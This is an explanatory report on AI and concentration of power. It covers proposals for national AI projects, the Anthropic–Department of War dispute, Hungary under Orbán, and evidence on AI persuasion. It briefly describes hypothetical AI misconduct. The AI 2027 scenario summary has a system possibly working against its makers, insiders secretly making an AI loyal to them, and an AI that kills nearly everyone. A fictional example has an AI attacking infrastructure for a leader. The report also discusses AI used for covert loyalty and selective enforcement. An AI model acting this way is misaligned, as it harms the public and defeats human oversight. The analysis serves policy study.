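A single national AI project would transfer far more power than any measure of 2026. The best-known official proposal for one came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, by which it meant AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission proposed long contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies under defence rules, rather than a government laboratory.

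Others want public ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. But he also warns that the industry is embedding itself in what he calls the Security State, and nationalisation could hand the technology to those agencies. The effect of nationalisation would depend on which part of the government took over and who could overrule it.

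A milder proposal is to give governments "golden shares" in AI companies, which would let them block a company's decisions when public safety is at risk but would not give them the models. Kim describes calls for these shares in *Why we need a TVA for AI*. He takes the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that developed hydroelectric power in the American South, as a precedent for wider public control of computing and electricity. An official could still abuse a golden share's veto to punish a company, but could not use the company's AI to spy on opponents.

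*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, describes how a full merger might come about. An American company called OpenBrain automates its research, and a whistleblower reveals that its newest system may be working against its makers. After a public outcry, the White House puts the company under an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. About ten people then decide whether to keep using the system.

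The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee presses on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing industry, to move most of the rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The AI stays under human control, but the committee's members must decide whose orders it will follow. Kokotajlo and his co-authors point out that a few insiders could secretly make it loyal to themselves. Centralizing control this way protects the public from the AI, but it gives a small committee more power than any government has ever had.

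The scenario is fiction, and its timetable may be wrong. The 2026 incidents also went differently at the stage where they can be compared with it. When the White House learned that a company had lost control of its agents, it asked for promises. But the scenario explains how a merger could happen without anyone planning to seize power, because each step addresses a real problem and the committee begins as a check on the company.

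### The arguments for and against

Supporters argue that one project would be easier to protect from spies. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most valuable thing to steal because a thief can use them to run the model on other machines. A company may not be able to keep out a large state's intelligence service. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve the security of its weights, which suggests that it considered its existing protection inadequate.

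The argument from rivalry with China starts from the short American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to 12 months, roughly in line with Epoch AI's average of seven months. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Merging the American companies would give one project all their chips and staff. It would also end the race between them, so the project could spend time on safety without being overtaken by a domestic competitor.

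In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the underlying view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They also assume that the winner could control its AI, which many researchers doubt. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won the race might not remain stable at home. If the doctrine is right, who runs the project matters as much as whether it beats China.

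The main argument against one project is that whoever controls it has no domestic rival. But one project would also give foreign spies fewer targets. In an invented example, if three equal companies each had an independent 20% chance of having their model weights stolen, a foreign state would have a 49% chance of at least one success, which is all it needs. With one project that was no better guarded, the chance would be 20%.

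Suppose each company also has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to rule. If such a person needs to control the whole frontier, the chance of that is 10% with one project and 0.1% with three. Splitting the work therefore makes a monopoly less likely, though it also makes theft more likely.

The real difference is probably smaller in both cases. A single project would attract more spies, and one president could put pressure on three companies at once. A captured company might also pull ahead of the other two. But the example shows that better security does not settle the argument, because a well-guarded project could still have the wrong person in charge.

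Hadshar and Davidson, the Forethought researchers, weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They were unsure whether centralising would improve security or slow the race, partly because a large American project might prompt China to speed up. They thought centralising would probably worsen the concentration of power, and tentatively concluded that it was a bad idea. Their conclusion seems right for a project under the president's sole direction, but less clearly right for one that Congress funds each year and that courts and outside auditors can inspect.

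Nuclear weapons are a rough precedent for a national AI project. The US government has owned them since 1945, and no president has used them to take over the country. That is evidence that a democracy can own a terrible technology, although AI is a harder case because it is far more useful for governing. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite lesson from history, that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a good reason to ask for evidence that central control is needed, but calls to control nuclear weapons would have fit it too, and most governments did keep control of those.

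### Whether rivals would sabotage it

A national project might also provoke an attack. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would expect the rival either to succeed and dominate it or to lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, so it would have a strong reason to stop the project.

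A rival state could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt the AI's training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power supply and finally bomb the buildings. Since each side would know that the other could do this, neither would make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that it counts against a Manhattan-style project, because rivals could easily detect and attack one.

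Several critics doubt that the threat would work. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may not be able to see how close a rival is, because a decisive advance could come from a better method that needs no new buildings. The AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a project permanently and point out that there is no agreed red line. A state that guesses wrong could start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence has never required perfect knowledge, and that states will consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine.

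History supports part of each position. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later destroyed Iranian centrifuges, so states do attack programs they fear. But neither country had nuclear weapons, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Covert interference with an American or Chinese AI project therefore seems plausible, while an open attack on a nuclear power would be a much larger step.

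Even effective deterrence would protect only other countries. China might sabotage an American project that threatened it, but would have little reason to act if a president used a modest lead against his own citizens. The fear of sabotage could also make such abuse easier, because it would justify secrecy, military guards and tight limits on who has access. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do see the danger at home, and Amadori and colleagues quote their warning that AI surveillance might make possible "an unshakable totalitarian regime".

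### Limiting emergency powers before an AI emergency

The Cato Institute proposes that American states decide now what a governor may do in an AI emergency. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind.

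Cato wants a governor's declaration to require objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company whose system caused the incident. Public anxiety or a company's own warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it. It would also have a fixed end date, and every renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.

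Under the third limit, the law would list the powers a governor could use in an AI incident and leave out the most sweeping, such as seizing property or suspending unrelated statutes. The governor could still act in the first hours of an incident.

Under such a law, the warnings from AI company employees in November would not have justified an emergency. The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have either, since Cato's example of a suitable trigger is an AI attack that disrupts the power grid. Verifying an incident would be the hardest part, because much of the evidence is on the servers of the company involved. Unless an independent body already had a legal right to that evidence when the emergency began, it would have to rely on what the company chose to share.

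Cato's main argument for acting early comes from the pandemic. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, when people's views of the rules depended heavily on their views of the governor. Nobody yet knows which party would benefit from limits on AI emergency powers, so agreement should be easier now.

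Regular votes are a weak protection when the legislature is loyal to the leader, as in El Salvador. A requirement for fresh evidence would help only if a court could reject bad evidence.

Cato's detailed proposals are for governors, but a president could do more damage. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare a national emergency and renew it every year. Congress can end it by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019, would have ended most declarations after 30 days unless Congress approved them.

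Neither reform would have covered the June 12 directive, because the government cited national security authorities and did not need to declare an AI emergency. Congress would have to put similar limits on export controls: a stated reason, a short deadline, and a judge who can see the evidence.

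## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

In February 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic remove two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, so the government stopped using Claude and tried to make other companies stop too. The dispute tested how much a state and an AI company need each other. An AI supplier can legally gain influence over a state that depends heavily on it. But if the state can punish its suppliers at will, whoever runs the state can decide how their AI is used.

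### The contract and the two excluded uses

The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Most of the facts she recorded are undisputed.

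The department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work with looser rules than the commercial version. Staff could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the department asked the model, and could not alter a copy or switch it off after delivery. The department gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force.

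In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract the department signed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent that. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he thought current models were too unreliable to control them and offered to work with the department on improving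 reliability.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should decide.

### The ultimatum and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Amodei said the government had never applied it to an American company. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous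 and the other that it was essential, but both put pressure on Anthropic to accept.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

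Hegseth's boycott threatened Anthropic with much larger losses than the end of its contract would have. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries. The company told the court that, by its own estimate, the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the contract.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of the ban. OpenAI accepted use of its AI for all lawful purposes but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and AI that directs autonomous weapons by itself. However, the weapons clause it published applied only where law or department policy already required human control. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that by May 1 the department had also agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified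 systems. These companies presumably accepted "any lawful use" too, given Hegseth's January order.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on March 9. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic fitted that description.

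The department changed its argument during the lawsuit. It first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to delivered models, the department argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, was also negotiating the contract. The day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

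In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on September 25. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin discussed. The agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the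 problem.

The majority accepted Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the law it was applying did not require one. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require a bad motive. Unlike Lin, the majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim that the government had punished it for its opinions.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to other companies, since the leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests. Forethought wants the models to refuse to help with coups as well. The department could now treat such a refusal as a supply chain risk, but it would have to show that its concern was reasonable. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that the ruling could discourage developers from building safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens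 Federal AI Procurement*.

In early December 2026 the department could still remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not stop other agencies from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

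Anthropic survived the dispute. It signed the White House accord four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. On November 19 it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Lin had suspended the boycott within a month, so Anthropic's success does not show that a company could survive a lasting one.

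### What each side could lose

A supplier's hold over a state is roughly what the state would lose by switching to the next best supplier. Part of that loss comes from using a weaker model, and this part grows with the supplier's lead. The rest comes from the work of switching, such as rewriting software, retraining staff and repeating security tests. That work grows with the number of systems that depend on the model.

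Suppose, using invented figures, that a department is choosing a supplier for two years, and each month of lag behind the best model costs it $10 million a year. Moving to another supplier costs $60 million if only a few offices use the current model, or $300 million if many systems depend on it. If the current supplier leads by three months and only a few offices use its model, switching costs 3 × 10 × 2 + 60, or $120 million in total.

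| Supplier's lead | Loss from switching, light use | Loss from switching, heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | $120 million | $360 million |
| Two years | $540 million | $780 million |

If the department would pay up to $200 million to be free of the supplier's limits, it switches suppliers only when the supplier's lead is short and the department's use is light. In the other three cases, accepting the limits is cheaper than switching.

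The example probably understates the effect of a two-year lead, because it assumes every month of delay does the same harm. Epoch AI estimates that AI progresses by 14 points a year on its index. At that rate, a three-month lead is 3.5 points and a two-year lead is 28, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A slightly weaker model can do most of the same jobs a little worse, but a much weaker one may be unable to do some of them.

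When a supplier withdraws, a state loses less if it can keep using the copy of the model it already has. That copy would stay better than anything rivals sold for about as long as the supplier's lead, so a two-year lead would give the state much more time to prepare than a three-month lead. The state loses this protection if the supplier runs the model on its own servers and can cut off access.

In February 2026 Anthropic was probably closest to the case with a short lead and light use. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, and within about two months it had agreements with eight of them. But switching would take time, and the government allowed six months for it. Adevărul cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

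Anthropic's position improved in April, when it announced Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking skills made it unusually valuable. Within weeks Amodei was discussing cooperation with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. The government was still defending the designation in court. A lead in one important skill therefore seems to have made some officials more eager to work with Anthropic, but it did not make the department drop the designation.

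The government also had four ways to hurt Anthropic. Cancelling a contract takes away one customer, whereas a blacklist can also drive away customers that have no dispute with the company. Officials can use licensing to stop sales altogether. The June export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, which Harris and Cho date to June 30. Finally, an order under the Defense Production Act might force a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to make unwilling researchers build a good successor.

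A longer lead gives the government more reason to compromise with a company, but also more reason to use these powers against it. If a two-year lead made one company the only supplier of a model that mattered in a war, officials might decide that they could not tolerate the company's limits on the model's use and take control of the company.

### Who should set the limits

The government's supporters see a private company trying to limit an elected government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Voters cannot remove Amodei the way they can remove a president. A company with worse motives could use the same kind of limit to obstruct a lawful operation or extract political favours. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic suggested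 the department phone it for permission if it needed an exception to a limit. That would be a bad arrangement during a battle. Anthropic denies wanting a role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought one beyond its usage rules.

On the other view, the government was removing a limit on two uses of AI that could help a leader keep power. AI makes surveillance a much stronger tool of control by making it cheap, and fully autonomous weapons do not need soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. Parnell's assurance that the department wanted neither does not bind his successors. By demanding "all lawful uses", the department also left the limits to the law, which the government interprets first and courts often review only later.

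The department could choose another supplier, which largely resolves the first concern. Amodei had offered to help it switch, so Anthropic was not trying to keep it from leaving. Concern about a company's veto can justify ending the contract, but not a boycott of Anthropic by companies that do no military business.

But the limits gave the public weak protection. They bound the department only while it used Claude, and it soon found suppliers with fewer objections. Congress could protect Americans better by restricting the purchase of their data and setting rules for autonomous weapons, because those laws would apply no matter which company supplied the AI.

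### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, was closer to the case with a long lead and heavy use. Ukrainian forces started using it days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and soon relied on it to communicate and to direct drones and artillery. No other satellite network could have replaced it on that scale.

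In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered staff to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost their communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine by blocking terminals that Russian troops were using without permission.

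Musk could affect a single operation because SpaceX runs Starlink as a live service and can change its coverage within hours. Anthropic had no such power over the copies of Claude it had delivered. It could only set general terms and decide whether to supply the next version. An AI company that ran a model for an army on the company's own servers would have power more like Musk's.

Ukraine also had little leverage over SpaceX. It could not credibly threaten to blacklist its only supplier, and it had no legal power to compel an American company. Washington did have leverage over SpaceX, which it could use to put pressure on Ukraine. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility, in talks about Ukraine's minerals, of cutting off Starlink, though Musk denied this. Most countries would have to buy the best AI from abroad, so they could depend on both a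 foreign company and its government. The June directive against Anthropic, which applied to every foreign national, shows how quickly a government can use that power.

### What the public could see

Both sides argued openly about their principles, but much of the evidence about the government's motives came out only because Anthropic sued.

| Step | When it happened | How the public learned of it |
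|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Michael exchange emails and draft contract terms | December 2025 to March 2026 | Unnamed sources described the talks to reporters; the emails came out in the lawsuit |
| Hegseth orders "any lawful use" clauses | January 9, 2026 | Public memorandum |
| Hegseth threatens Anthropic | February 24 | Unnamed sources told reporters the same day; Amodei's statement and court papers later added details |
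| Trump and Hegseth announce the bans | February 27 | Social media, at once |
| Amodei criticises OpenAI and the department in a message to staff | February 27 | Leak to the press, March 4 |
| Michael writes the risk assessment | March 2 | Lawsuit |
| Michael says a deal is "very close" | March 4 | Lawsuit |

In the leaked message, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He apologised for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

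Anthropic did not see the government's full reasons until after it sued. Without Michael's memo and his later email, outsiders would have found it much harder to judge whether the department really feared sabotage. A supplier that quietly accepted the department's terms would have had no reason to sue, and the public might never have learned what those terms were.

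## Hungary from 2010 to 2026: checks removed by lawful steps

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026 and weakened almost every institution that could overrule him, mostly through laws that parliament passed by the required majority. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) calls this executive aggrandizement: an elected leader weakens the checks on his power one by one, making it progressively harder for opponents to challenge him. Its defining feature is that voters, legislators or a freely elected official approve each change, which lets the leader claim a democratic mandate for it.

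Self-coups have become much rarer. Bermeo counts five in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on his power step by step, is now more common. A leader with better AI than his opponents could also use this method, and Hungary shows how much power a leader can gain from it without an AI advantage.

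### The steps from 2010 to 2020

In April 2010 Orbán's party Fidesz and its small ally won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. An older rule required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new constitution, but a two-thirds majority could repeal that rule, and the two parties repealed it in July.

Fidesz began with the Constitutional Court, changing how parliament nominated judges so that the governing party no longer needed the opposition's consent. When the court struck down a retroactive tax in autumn 2010, parliament removed the court's power to review most budget and tax laws. In 2011 parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats.

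Parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, on April 18, 2011, after about nine days of debate that opposition parties boycotted. *The Autocracy Playbook* (Saravakos, 2026), a study for a network of free-market think tanks, explains that the constitution protected Fidesz's policies from later governments by requiring a two-thirds majority to change the flat income tax and the rules on dozens of other matters. A party that narrowly beat Fidesz could therefore take office and still be unable to govern as it wished.

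A law then lowered the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, forcing out more than 200 of them, many in senior posts. The European Union's top court ruled against the law in November 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the vacancies. András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court, had criticised these reforms and lost his post three years early. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2014 that his removal was linked to his criticism, according to the Associated Press's *Hungary’s Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026).

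The election law of December 2011 cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and redrew every constituency. In 2014 Fidesz won about 44.5% of the party-list vote and 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. Saravakos notes that Orbán never took away anyone's right to vote, which would have been far more visible.

Fidesz gained control of the media more slowly, largely through money. The government placed its advertising with friendly outlets, so independent ones lost income, and businessmen close to Orbán bought many of them. Népszabadság, the largest national daily, closed without warning in October 2016. In November 2018 the owners of about 476 pro-Fidesz outlets donated them to a single foundation on the same day, and the government exempted the merger from competition review.

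Orbán had already removed most checks on his power by the time of the pandemic. On March 30, 2020, parliament let the government override laws by decree, with no end date. The government gave up that power in June, but parliament granted it similar powers in November. One decree transferred a Samsung factory's tax revenue from Göd, a town with an opposition mayor, to a county assembly that Fidesz controlled.

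### How fast democracy declined

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index uses expert surveys to score countries from 0 to 1 on the quality of elections, civil liberties, and the strength of courts and parliament. Hungary's score fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023. The average for other EU countries was almost the same as Hungary's in 2009 and fell only to 0.73. Saravakos finds that Hungary's steepest fall came between 2010 and 2014. Its score for freedom of expression and alternative sources of information fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

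V-Dem's experts may be too harsh on a government they dislike, so the exact figures are best read with some caution. But Freedom House (2026), an American organisation that rates countries separately from V-Dem, also gave Hungary only 43 out of 100 and called it a "transitional or hybrid regime".

A gradual route can be quite fast. Fidesz replaced the constitution, the election law and much of the senior judiciary in about 20 months. Each change had its own legal justification and was often challenged in its own lawsuit, but Fidesz was also changing the courts that could have stopped it. European judges ruled against several of the laws, usually too late to prevent the harm. In 2020, for example, they ruled against a law that had already driven the Central European University from Budapest to Vienna.

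### The defeat and what followed

Orbán lost the election on April 12, 2026, and conceded. Turnout was 79%, the highest since the end of communism. The Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 53% of the list vote and 141 seats, while Fidesz won 39% and 52 seats.

Several things had gone wrong for Orbán. Hungary had some of the highest inflation in the EU in 2022 and 2023, and the EU had frozen billions of euros in funding. In February 2024 it emerged that the president, a Fidesz politician, had pardoned a man who helped cover up child abuse. Magyar, a party insider and the former husband of Orbán's justice minister, then broke with Fidesz and gave the opposition a single strong leader.

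The election law also helped Magyar, because Fidesz's rules for turning votes into seats favoured the largest party, which by 2026 was Tisza. Under a proportional system, Tisza's share of the vote would have given it about 109 seats, enough to govern but 24 short of two-thirds. Magyar would then have had no legal way to remove Orbán's constitution, president or judges.

With 141 seats, he began at once. On June 15 parliament voted 135 to 50, with six abstentions, to bar anyone who had been prime minister for eight years from holding the office again, Observador's *Parlamento húngaro aprova revisão constitucional que limita mandados do primeiro-ministro* (2026) reports. The limit bars Orbán, who had served for 20 years. The same package abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had created in 2023 to investigate foreign influence and which his critics saw as a tool of intimidation.

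Orbán's government had also moved state property beyond its successors' control. By 2026 it had created 34 foundations that held valuable public assets and included 21 universities, according to Republika's *Унгарскиот парламент го ограничи максималниот мандат на премиерот на осум години*. The June amendment let the state take over the founders' rights and close the foundations. Without a two-thirds majority, a new government might have had to leave the property with the foundations.

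President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen in 2024, refused to resign. Parliament amended the constitution to end his term, and he left office on July 20. Baka, the judge whom Orbán's government had removed, replaced him in August. On December 2 Magyar announced that the government would soon present a bill on drafting a new constitution, according to *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

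Fidesz calls all this tyranny. Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier* reports that Fidesz says the term limit was written for one man, and that Tisza replies it will bind Magyar as well. Baka himself warned parliament against revenge. Magyar has used Orbán's method of changing the constitution with one party's votes. Removing a president who can send laws to the Constitutional Court weakens a check, at least for a while, but a term limit on the prime minister strengthens one. The better test will be whether the new constitution makes it easier or harder to vote Magyar out.

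### How durable Orbán's power was

An election ended Orbán's control, so it was never entrenched. This supports Bermeo's view that current forms of backsliding are easier to reverse than older ones. Hungary's recovery may still fail. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), finds that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, but it cites Zambia as a country where such a recovery proved fragile.

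Hungary is also a single case, and Orbán's defeat depended on a large swing of votes. *Democracy in Trouble*, a comparison of countries where elected leaders tried to dismantle democracy, finds that democracy survived where those leaders made serious policy blunders or miscalculations. Where it broke down, the leaders mostly avoided such mistakes or limited the harm. Orbán's defeat fits this pattern, which is not very reassuring, because a leader with better advice might make fewer mistakes.

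### What advanced AI could have added

AI would have made little difference in 2010 and 2011, when Orbán needed seats in parliament and already had enough lawyers. József Szájer, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, said he had written much of the new constitution on his iPad. An AI system could have drafted the laws faster and found more loopholes, but even without one, parliament debated the constitution for only nine days.

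AI would have been more useful later, for keeping power. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let them do so, and a leader could use those powers against his opponents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tax office can audit 2,000 of a country's 500,000 firms each year, and that 5,000 firms donate to the opposition or advertise in independent newspapers. The office could audit at most 40% of those 5,000, and people would notice that it was auditing no one else. If AI cut the work per audit by nine-tenths, the same staff could do 20,000 audits, enough to cover all 5,000 disfavoured firms and about 3% of the rest. The office could then point to thousands of government supporters it had also audited.

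Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office, which no longer exists, could only investigate and publish reports. With AI, it could have examined the accounts and public statements of every organisation in the country critical of the government, though this is conjecture. The same capacity could make enforcement fairer, because an office that can check everybody does not have to choose whom to check. Much depends on whether an independent body can see how the system selects its targets.

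Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of apparent Hamas supporters. This is close to what Forethought describes, because the government already had the power to cancel visas but not the staff to read so many posts. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the wider policy of targeting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech was unconstitutional. AI can therefore reduce the staff needed for selective enforcement, but courts can still rule against it.

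Forethought thinks replacing officials with obedient AI systems would be especially dangerous in bodies that check the government, such as electoral commissions. In Hungary, the opposition can send its own members to the committees that count votes at polling stations. If a government system counted the votes instead, those members could observe less of the process.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, saying it would end corruption in government contracts. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for the system. Ministers ordinarily answer to a prime minister, but an honest human minister could have resigned in protest or refused to favour the prime minister's friends. In the United States, Reuters reported in April 2025 that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had heard that Elon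 Musk's team was using AI to search staff messages for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI for personnel decisions. If the report was right, AI can make human officials more obedient without replacing them.

Orbán could get loyal officials without AI by appointing them, often for nine years. But people's loyalty can change when power does, and two men acted in ways that an AI system loyal to Orbán would not have. Sulyok reluctantly signed the amendment that ended his own presidency. Magyar had held posts in state bodies under Fidesz before he turned against it. In 2024 he published a recording, made while his former wife was still justice minister, in which she described how officials had tampered with evidence in a corruption case.

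However, a new government might find an AI system openly loyal to the defeated leader easier to remove than a judge with years left in his term. It could shut the system down or replace it on its first day. Automation would protect the leader only if he still controlled the system after leaving office, if its loyalty was secret, or if the state could not function without it.

Forethought's last point about backsliding is that a leader with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to plan campaigns, build alliances and remove checks in an order that always left him a plausible excuse. In its fictional example, the head of state also has his AI attack the country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power. Orbán's election law gave an advantage to the largest party, and a good adviser might have warned him that this would become dangerous once Fidesz fell behind. Parliament could have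 changed the law at any time before the election, but when it redrew some constituencies in 2024, it kept that advantage.

The opposition could have asked an AI system for advice too. A government would have needed much better AI than the public to gain a large strategic advantage, and no government is known to have had such a lead. Leaders also ignore good advice, particularly warnings that they are unpopular.

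### How persuasive AI is

A leader who could reliably change voters' minds would not need to weaken the courts or redraw constituencies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI persuasion. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

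In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI model or a human who tried to change their mind. The researchers chose the partner at random and did not say which it was. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

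The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | How much further AI shifted opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
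| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

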